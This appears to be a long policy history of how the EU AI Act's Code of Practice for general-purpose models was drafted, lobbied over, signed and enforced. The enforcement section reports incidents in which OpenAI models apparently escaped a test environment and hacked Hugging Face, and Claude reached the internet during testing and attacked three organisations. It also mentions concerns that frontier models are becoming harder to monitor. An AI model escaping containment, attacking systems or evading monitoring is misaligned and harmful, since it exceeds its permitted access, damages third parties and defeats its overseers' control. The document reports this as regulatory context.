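The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2022 letter, did not sign this one. It may have agreed with the narrowing, had other priorities or not been asked to sign. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, had criticised the Commission's approach to the Code, but his published remarks do not concern the list.

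The chairs gave the clearest support for a narrow list. Some of them shared the safety organisations' concerns but did not represent those organisations. Other safety researchers were at least content with the outcome. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who had given the drafters feedback, praised the four specified risks as a significant improvement. The article does not discuss the removal of discrimination.

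Safety organisations probably gained a little from the narrowing, since a shorter list lets evaluators and regulators concentrate on the dangers that worry these groups most. But weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had been on the list since the first draft, so the drafters did not need to remove discrimination to make room for them. No known document links its removal to any concession on safety. The change modestly favoured safety organisations over rights organisations, though two of the groups that might have benefited protested against it.

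The April letter is also the first known joint statement in this history by safety organisations and a rightsholders' organisation. The European Writers' Council signed it alongside Pour Demain and The Future Society. If documented cooperation counts as an alliance, this was one, but it was shallow, because the letter does not mention copyright and makes no demand about dangerous capabilities. Authors' groups had argued since 2023 that copyright is a fundamental right. That may have given the Council another reason to object when the drafters made protecting such rights optional, but the signatories did not make this argument.

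### Who tests the model

External evaluation was a larger gain for safety organisations. The Future of Life Institute had asked for compulsory outside assessment in 2022, but the final Act did not require it. The Code restored a version of it for companies that sign the chapter.

In the second draft, a company would have had to bring in outsiders to assess a particular risk only if it lacked the necessary expertise or could not show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market. The chairs explained that providers had complained about unnecessary work and a shortage of qualified evaluators, and feared that the measure would become a system of prior approval. Others had insisted on mandatory testing before release, and the conditions were a compromise.

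The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default, which CDT welcomed despite its other objections. The final chapter kept this default with two exceptions. A company need not use outside assessors if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the chapter. It may also proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

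The first exception would be little use to a company whose new model was much more capable than its last, because the new model's test scores must be no higher than the old one's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The second exception is easier to abuse, because a public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as an early search, even if the company offers terms that few good evaluators would accept. The AI Office would have to notice this from the company's explanation.

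The evaluators have limited power even when they take part. The company chooses them, and it must report how their findings influenced its decision but does not have to follow them. CDT pointed out that under the third draft, evaluators would examine only the risks the company had selected. The final text works in much the same way, so a company that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model does not need an outside test for it. WITNESS regretted that the final text had no stronger requirement for third-party evaluation.

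Independent evaluators get broader access after release. The company must give enough of them free access to its most capable model, to a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. Few participants had objected to the first draft's measure on post-release assessment, so the resistance was mainly to tests that might delay a product.

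### How much companies decide for themselves

No draft specified how much risk was unacceptable. The second came closest, since its risk tiers were to be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. The chairs removed this in the third draft because it conflicted with letting each company define its own tiers. They also dropped all the performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. If a rival of Heron's maker considered tier 2 acceptable without special safeguards, both companies could in principle follow the chapter, though each would have to justify its choice.

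Papadatos compared this unfavourably with aviation, where the American regulator accepts fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He wanted regulators to set explicit limits for AI eventually, but conceded that this was still hard to do for every risk. There is no equivalent of aviation's decades of flight data for biological attacks involving AI, so a number written into the Code in 2025 would have been mostly a guess.

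CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that defining tiers in advance would at least stop companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. This is a little too optimistic, because a company may still update its framework. But it would have to record and explain the change and send the AI Office the new version within five business days, so it could not lower its standards without the office knowing.

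Companies also gained discretion over security. The third draft would have required them to meet at least level SL3 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. In the final chapter they set their own goal, although it must cover the outside groups and insiders described above. The third draft also committed companies not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final chapter mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance* that the EU whistleblowing directive, on which the chapter otherwise relies, probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. The chairs recognised this gap and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for such reports.

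The public sees much less than the regulator. The second draft encouraged companies to publish their frameworks and model reports with sensitive parts removed, while the final chapter requires them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET objected that this prevents proper public scrutiny. Papadatos saw it as progress, because several companies had not published any safety framework. The rule could lead the most secretive companies to publish more, while requiring less of the others than they already published.

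### Did the chapter go beyond what companies already did?

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Much of the safety section was therefore not new to the industry.

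CSET nevertheless concluded that the final chapter went far beyond existing practice. Papadatos pointed out that no company's framework fully covered all four risks the chapter specifies. Anthropic's, for example, did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. The chapter also requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, whereas they had generally only compared test results with capability thresholds.

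These findings are compatible. Five companies may each have written about a different part of a measure, and a relevant sentence in a policy document does not show that the company did what it describes. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance. The chapter combined practices that were scattered across the industry, made them more specific and connected them to a law that carries fines. This was a smaller step for a company that already had a detailed framework than it would have been for one with none.

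The Act covers only models on the EU market, which safety researchers also saw as a gap that better drafting could not have closed. If Heron's maker never released the model and used it only for its own AI research, the chapter would not apply. Papadatos considered this a crucial omission because some of the most serious loss-of-control scenarios involve models that a company uses internally.

### Copyright as the bigger target

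An anonymous representative of an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper, the employers' federation BusinessEurope likewise called copyright the "make or break" chapter for the Code.

If this is right, rightsholders may have unintentionally helped safety organisations by drawing companies' attention and lobbying away from the risk measures. The remark is good evidence of how one informed participant saw the pressure. But nonprofits did not attend the providers' workshops, so the speaker may have missed much of the resistance to the safety measures.

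A simpler explanation is that companies might have fought the copyright measures harder than the safety measures even if the two had been in separate codes. Soder and Prović observe that most of the Code follows principles that governments and companies had already accepted internationally, for example at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and that copyright is the notable exception. A company could accept measures similar to its own safety policy at fairly low cost. Due diligence on training data was less familiar and could produce evidence for copyright lawsuits.

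The drafts don't clearly show whether fighting the copyright measures left companies less able to resist the safety measures. In the third draft, the chairs weakened several copyright measures and strengthened external evaluation, which is consistent with copyright absorbing most of the pressure. But in the same draft they also made it optional to assess discrimination as a risk and dropped comparable risk tiers. In the final text, copyright commitments on opt-outs and piracy became firmer, while external evaluation remained the default. If companies had only a fixed capacity to resist, a gain for one side should have tended to mean a loss for the other, and this did not happen consistently.

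## The final negotiations and the selective signatures of 2025

Meta had already refused to sign the Code when the AI Office published the third draft on 11 March 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels event in February that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible", according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. He said that the new American administration was prepared to defend US technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what they experienced in Europe. The same month, a Google executive told Politico that the Code went too far on copyright and third-party testing of models.

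The AI Office had until 2 May to finish the Code. The legal duties would apply from 2 August whether or not it did.

### What a signature was worth

In *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, Haeck (2025) wrote that the Code's success depended on whether companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. The Commission therefore needed a text that achieved its aims but was acceptable to these companies and to the Trump administration.

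A company could ask for changes and hint that it might not sign without them. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some people in the EU had made signatures from large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let those companies dilute the Code by threatening not to sign. They also wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, so this was partly a complaint from the safety side.

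The Commission also had leverage. It could write common rules if the Code failed, or it could give the Code "general validity", which would make it the official measure of compliance even for companies that had not signed. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to remember this. The Commission could tolerate one refusal to sign, since the company would still have to obey the Act, but refusals by most of the large developers would have been a serious problem.

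The Commission also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Code if they didn't fully implement every commitment immediately. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* quotes this promise and reports that some commentators saw it as an incentive to sign. This leniency made all three chapters easier to accept without changing their wording.

### The American letter and the missed deadline

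In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form, according to the MLex news report *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). Haeck quotes the Mission's complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", an objection US companies had been making for months.

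Stieffatre's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* may overstate the US Mission's position in reporting that it called for the Code's withdrawal. STM, an association of academic publishers, reports in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Mission's letter acknowledged improvements in the draft and asked for more flexibility, less prescriptive measures and better protection of trade secrets. Volpicelli and colleagues add that the US government offered its technology experts to EU officials for further discussion. This suggests that it would have accepted a weaker Code.

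None of these accounts suggests that the US government wanted to weaken one chapter to save another. The letter probably put pressure on both chapters, because the request about trade secrets was mainly about what companies would have to disclose, and "prescriptive" was a common industry complaint about the safety measures.

It is hard to tell how much difference the letter made. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reports that an AI Office official called American companies "very proactive" and said their attitude had not changed since the new administration took office. The official was trying to win signatures and so had reason to say this, but most of the large American developers did eventually sign.

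Accounts differ on why the code of practice missed its 2 May deadline. The AI Office told participants that it was "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and allowing four weeks for comments on its guidelines, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, reported that the delay was meant to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. Slaughter and May attributed part of the delay to copyright, since neither AI developers nor the creative industries were comfortable with the draft.

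All these reasons could be true. Rightsholders had rejected the third draft, and STM reports that Spain wanted a comprehensive revision. Companies were therefore not alone in seeking more time, but only they could refuse to sign.

### Calls to postpone the Act

By early July, some companies wanted to delay the law as well as the Code. Euronews reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, had asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to Claims Journal's *EU* (2025), Google, Meta and several EU governments also called for a delay, partly because there was still no Code. This argument was somewhat circular, since company objections were one reason the Code was late.

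Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, supported a pause, while Spain's digital minister spoke of "synchronizing our clocks", according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. Delaying the duties on general-purpose models would have delayed both the copyright and the risk rules. The Commission ruled out a delay on 4 July. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "There is no stop the clock," but left open whether the Code might apply only from the end of the year, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

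This decision strengthened the Commission's position. Companies now knew the duties would begin on 2 August, so a finished Code was more useful to them than further negotiation over its wording.

### The last changes

On 9 July, a cross-party group of MEPs, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Michael McNamara, protested against "the last-minute removal of key areas of the code", including public transparency, and against weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes their questions to the Commission. The MEPs asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on these changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, according to *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews).

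The Commission published the Code the next day. Within a week, Benifei and McNamara endorsed it as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They may have disliked the changes and still thought the Code worth having. Benifei also told Andrews's publication that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He did not describe the concessions or any exchange between chapters.

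Peukert later wrote that the published text already reflected the positions and "red lines" of all the key actors, reasoning that companies and the EU institutions could not otherwise have signed and approved it within three weeks. This is the clearest known indication from a drafter that companies' red lines influenced the final text, but it does not show which measures they refused to accept.

### Who signed, and why

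OpenAI said soon after the Code's publication that it would sign. The company considered the Code a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral also said it would sign, although it had just asked for a two-year delay.

Meta confirmed that it would not sign the Code. Kaplan said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and the company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, Reuters reports. Neither objection was specifically about copyright. Nemitz and Oueslati had already observed that Meta announced its decision months before the text was final, which they took as a sign that signatures had little to do with the Code's content. That may be true of Meta, but it could also have refused early to seek changes.

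Google signed all three chapters of the Code, announcing its decision on 30 July. In a statement quoted by Agence Europe, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he had objections to more than one chapter, warning that "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe.

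The next day, xAI announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This distinction was consistent with the earlier positions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner and a backer of the Future of Life Institute.

On 1 August the Commission named 26 early signatories. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and Aleph Alpha were among those that had joined OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The Commission also confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

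The list of signatories later changed, but not among the largest companies. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By 1 August there were 21. Eight had dropped off the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list was unchanged in September 2026, with Meta still absent and xAI still signed up to only one chapter.

### How one code became three

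The first two drafts were single documents. The third was split into four documents, one with a common preamble and all 18 commitments, and three with the detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The July version dropped the common document, leaving three chapters with separate authors.

On 8 May, the AI Office official said that the option of committing to only parts of the Code had "not been put on the table yet", Kroet reported. *AI model providers told they can opt out from parts of EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by 17 July the Commission had confirmed that companies could leave out chapters. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, saw a danger for its members in selective signatures and wrote in *Final AI Code of Practice Published* that it was watching the discussion of them "with concern".

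Peukert finds the legal position unclear, but Article 56(7) of the Act explicitly allows one kind of partial signature. A provider whose models do not pose systemic risk may commit only to the obligations in Article 53, which in practice means signing the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

xAI did the reverse. It signed the chapter on Article 55 and left out the two on Article 53. Peukert points out that Article 56(7) does not cover this case. The Commission had also spoken of a single code throughout the drafting, and even the signature form committed companies to "the Code of Practice". If it is legally one code, following only part of it might not be enough to demonstrate compliance with the duties that part covers.

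The Commission nevertheless accepted xAI's signature. Its guidelines also state that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect", which implies that it keeps the benefits of the chapters it signs. Peukert concludes that companies should also be able to choose other combinations, such as the Copyright chapter alone, and that the Code is in practice three codes.

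This account of the Commission's practice is persuasive, but it is less convincing as an argument about the Act. The Act expressly permits one form of partial signature, so a court could infer that legislators did not intend others. But Article 56(7) may only spare smaller providers from commitments that do not apply to them, without limiting what other companies may do. Peukert doubts that the Court of Justice will have to decide, because the companies benefit from the arrangement and will not dispute it while the Commission accepts it.

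### What xAI still had to prove

xAI still had all the duties in Article 53, but it had to show in a different way that it met them. Google can point to its commitment to obey robots.txt, and the AI Office can check whether its crawlers do so. xAI must first explain its own method, for example how its crawlers recognise an opt-out in a website's instructions or an image's metadata, and then show that the method satisfies Article 53. Nemitz and Oueslati expected such alternatives to require extensive work. How much work would depend on how closely the AI Office examined them.

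xAI's choice hurt rightsholders more where the Copyright chapter goes beyond the wording of Article 53. Under the Code, Google promised to let rightsholders, such as songwriters, complain if it breaks its copyright commitments, and to adopt safeguards against infringing output. xAI made neither promise, so the AI Office could not simply hold the company to them.

### Did copyright pay for the safety chapter?

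One explanation is that the Commission or the chairs softened the copyright measures so that companies would accept the safety chapter. The Commission had a motive, since it wanted companies to sign and they objected strongly to copyright duties. The third draft also fits fairly well. It was softer on copyright but firmer on outside evaluation, and it appeared a month after Kaplan threatened not to sign.

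The final text fits this explanation much less well, because many copyright commitments became stronger as the companies' decisions approached, when they should have become weaker. Culture Action Europe found "notable gains" for rightsholders because the chairs had replaced most promises of "best" or "reasonable" efforts with firm commitments. The trade association CCIA saw the same change, but complained on the day of publication that the copyright section "has worsened", citing the complaints procedure and the process for developing new opt-outs.

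CCIA had an interest in sounding dissatisfied, but it would have had little reason to single out the copyright chapter if it had just won a major concession there. The biggest late loss for rightsholders, the deletion of checks on third-party datasets, also has another explanation. Peukert had told participants that all categories of stakeholders criticised those checks.

In the joint statement published by IFPI on 30 July, the rightsholders wrote that their sectors were "being sold out in favour of those GenAI model providers". They did not blame safety organisations, though they would not necessarily have known about a private exchange.

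### Did separate chapters protect the safety rules?

The safety chapter may also have survived because companies could reject the copyright chapter without rejecting the whole Code. The best evidence is xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. If the Commission had insisted on a single signature, xAI might have accepted the whole Code, but its description of the copyright provisions suggests that it would more likely have refused. If so, allowing separate signatures gained the safety chapter a signatory and did little harm to the copyright chapter, which xAI would not have signed anyway.

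Only one large company used the option to sign some chapters and not others. Google signed the copyright chapter despite its objections, and Meta refused every chapter, including the one on safety. The Commission could also have kept the safety chapter if the copyright negotiations had collapsed, but they did not.

It is unlikely that anyone separated the texts for this purpose, because they were already separate in March, and in May the AI Office official still described partial signatures as an option that nobody had formally proposed. The Act puts the duties in different articles, and the groups drafting them had increasingly worked apart. The separation may have protected the safety chapter, but it seems to have resulted mostly from how the chairs worked.

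The separation of the copyright and safety chapters also does not explain what the safety chapter contains. Companies could bargain over each chapter individually, and Parliament's negotiators complained about late changes to the risk measures. The safety chapter could still lose provisions that companies disliked for reasons unrelated to copyright.

### Pressure on both chapters

The best-supported explanation is that the same companies and governments pressed for changes to both chapters. Google's February interview covered both copyright and outside testing. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a study for the European Policy Centre, conclude that industry strongly opposed strict measures on both subjects and won significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. The late losses they list on safety include whistleblower protection and the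 "adequacy assessments" that companies would have made before finishing a model.

Their study is imperfect evidence. They thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing, so it partly reflects the views of safety advocates. They also say the final copyright measures cover third-party datasets, although the chairs had deleted the commitment on those datasets. But their account of industry's demands matches what companies themselves said.

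*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes changes to the rules on opt-outs and many more changes to the safety measures. The safety changes would make outside assessment optional, remove manipulation from the list of risks that every company must assess, and end the requirement to submit an adequacy assessment four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model. The final Code kept outside assessment as the default and manipulation on the list, but dropped the adequacy assessments.

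The paper is also a reason to be cautious about a claim made that spring by an anonymous nonprofit representative, who said resistance to the safety measures was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. Most of the paper's five pages are about systemic risk, and one short recommendation is about copyright. A single paper cannot show how companies divided their efforts overall, and some may have discussed copyright elsewhere. But at least some in the industry still thought the safety measures were worth contesting in detail after the third draft had weakened the copyright section.

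This pressure did not weaken every measure, because the chairs were also responding to rightsholders, civil society and MEPs. Companies could not get everything they wanted if the Commission needed a text that Parliament's negotiators would tolerate.

No known report from these months describes a company accepting a safety measure in return for a weaker copyright measure, or the reverse. Bertuzzi's report on the missed deadline comes closest by linking the delay to the effort to win companies' support. That link is evidence that the Commission was seeking signatures, but not that it offered copyright concessions to protect the safety chapter.

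## Enforcement and copyright reform in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Safety organisations then urged the EU to use its new powers on the makers of the most capable models. Rightsholders also wanted enforcement, but they considered the AI Act's copyright duties too weak and were campaigning for new copyright law.

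### What the Commission can now do

The Commission acts through the AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, matches its powers to provisions of the Act:

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or order it off the market.
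- Under Article 101, it can fine the provider.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

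Evaluations are more useful for assessing risk than for checking copyright compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't settle whether the model complies. It also lets the Office investigate systemic risks directly. Testers can find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks or reproduces a particular novel, but they can't extract a list of its training sources, so the Office depends on the provider for that list.

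Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that has not published a training-content summary for an older model may therefore not have broken the law yet.

The AI Office is small for the job of enforcement. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

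Some people from the earlier campaigns now have formal roles under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, the group of 60 independent experts that supports enforcement. The Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs in November. CDT had opposed removing discrimination from the Code's mandatory list of risks.

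### The amendments of 2026

The Commission could easily have gained these powers later than it did. In July 2025, some European companies asked for a two-year delay. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council had formally adopted the package by early July, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026).

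The companies got a delay for high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not delay enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office could now enforce the duties on documentation, copyright policies, training summaries and systemic risk.

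IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that negotiators kept the August date for Article 53 despite industry requests for more time, but it doesn't name the companies that asked. Rightsholders and safety organisations both benefited from the decision, since the same date applied to Article 55. It is much less clear whether either group's lobbying influenced the decision.

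From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. The ban covers finished AI systems, not the models themselves, so it doesn't fully replace the risk assessments that 5Rights and its co-signatories had wanted in the Code. The ban may owe more to the images that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced on X than to their advocacy. Those images led the Commission to open an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January.

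### The first requests for information

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each request was titled "Simple request for information". He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

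Borak (2026) reported for MLex that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the most detailed account, reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect and monitor those models. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The article draws on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or answered its informal questions about copyright.

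Virkkunen also said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A request is therefore not a sign that the Commission thinks a company is more dangerous than its rivals.

The questions about safety that Virkkunen described, and those that followed in the autumn, correspond to specific duties:

| What the Commission asked about | Which rules it relates to |
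|---|---|
| How companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model | The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 |
| How much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with outside safety advice | The Code's Safety and Security chapter; Article 55 requires evaluation but not by outsiders |
| How companies monitor a model's use after release | The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Code spells out |
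| How many safety incidents occurred, and where they affected the EU | The duty to report serious incidents |
| Training summaries and copyright compliance | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) |

The question about outside evaluators is a small gain for safety organisations, which had long wanted outside assessment. A provider that hasn't signed the chapter must still answer the question, but can argue that it reduces risk in another way.

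If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate the company's models or demand specific changes.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

Two incidents gave the Commission a more urgent reason to ask questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

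Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the new rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices since the incidents. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

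Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may have been about how quickly the news arrived. The Digital SME Alliance, which had supported duties on model developers in 2023, called Europe's initial response "silence" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

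The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covered the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

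The Commission would have a stronger case if the models involved, or closely related versions, were already on sale in Europe. Their providers would then have had to assess and reduce the models' risks, and an escape during a test would be evidence of how well they had done so. The case would be much weaker for a prototype that no European customer could use. Safety researchers had criticised a similar gap in the Code's coverage of internal models.

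Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report. The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded to the scrutiny by proposing industry-led safety standards with government oversight, as Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They argued that industry practice changes quickly and that shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. Companies have the most technical knowledge in this area, but France, Germany and Italy had also proposed relying on developers' best practice in 2023, and this summer's incidents happened at two companies that had signed the Code.

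### The safety organisations' letter

In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French organisation working on AI safety, wrote an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk summarises their three main demands:

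- The Commission should fully enforce the Act and the Code, following its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.
- The EU should become able to check what providers report about matters such as their use of computing power and their evaluation results.
- EU leaders should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

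The second demand addresses the Code's reliance on companies' own testing. If the AI Office can't repeat an evaluation, it has to judge the company's account of it. Requests for information don't solve this because the company also writes the answers.

The signatories also wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. This claim went beyond what the Commission had publicly established, since it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected. The signatories' argument for greater capacity doesn't depend on the claim, because the incidents had already raised questions that the AI Office could not answer alone.

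Full enforcement of the Act and the Code would include their copyright provisions, so rightsholders could have supported the first demand. But the letter's arguments concern frontier risk, and Uuk's summary mentions no rightsholders' organisation among the letter's supporters.

### Were the copyright duties enforced less?

The Commission questioned many companies about copyright, but its only publicly known follow-up by early December was about safety. It went back to two developers after their models attacked other organisations, and it was considering formal investigations of both.

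This is a little surprising, because a missing training summary would make a simpler case. The AI Office would only need to show that a company had released a general-purpose model after August 2025 without publishing the summary. It would not need to test the model or decide whether the research exemption applied. According to Euractiv, many providers had disclosed very little about their training data and some had disclosed nothing.

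Vague summaries are harder to challenge than missing ones. The AI Office has to decide when a vague description breaks the rules and when the template allows that much secrecy.

Urgency probably explains some of the difference. A model that hacks another company creates an immediate security problem and makes headlines around the world, while the problem facing a novelist whose book may be in an undisclosed dataset changes little from month to month.

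Rightsholders also have less obvious ways to bring a problem to the AI Office. The European Commission describes three channels that the Office opened in August:

- The public can complain about providers of AI systems that the Office supervises.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider.
- People who work with providers can report violations confidentially.

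A newspaper that uses a model in its own chatbot might use the second channel. A newspaper that only suspects a provider of copying its articles doesn't clearly fit any of the three channels, though it can still write to the AI Office. The third channel resembles what the drafters of the safety chapter had asked for. The AI Office treats information from all three as confidential, so outsiders can't compare how many complaints it receives about copyright and about safety.

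### Parliament asks for new copyright rules

Rightsholders sought a better remedy even before enforcement began. On 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, with Axel Voss as rapporteur, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution gave rightsholders a large majority's backing for several demands they had failed to get into the AI Act, but it is not a law, since only the Commission can propose one.

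The most important proposals concern evidence. In the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), MEPs ask that providers itemise every copyrighted work they used in training, wherever it took place. They reject the argument that this information is a trade secret. They also want the rule to apply to companies that deploy AI systems, and to cover content that a system looks up while answering a question.

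If a provider didn't fully comply, a court would presume it had used the work in question, as associations of authors, publishers and producers had proposed in 2023. The provider could rebut this presumption by showing that it hadn't used the work, which would be easy if it had kept good records.

This would be a much better remedy than a longer summary, because staying silent would weaken a company's position in court. The itemised list is harder to defend because, without a register of copyrighted works, even an honest company could not be sure its list was complete. If any omission triggered the presumption, nearly every provider would face it.

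European Parliament's own summary lists further requests to the Commission:

- It should help rightsholders in each sector to negotiate voluntary collective licences, and look for a way to pay them for past use.
- It should consider having the EU's Intellectual Property Office manage opt-outs in a few standard formats.
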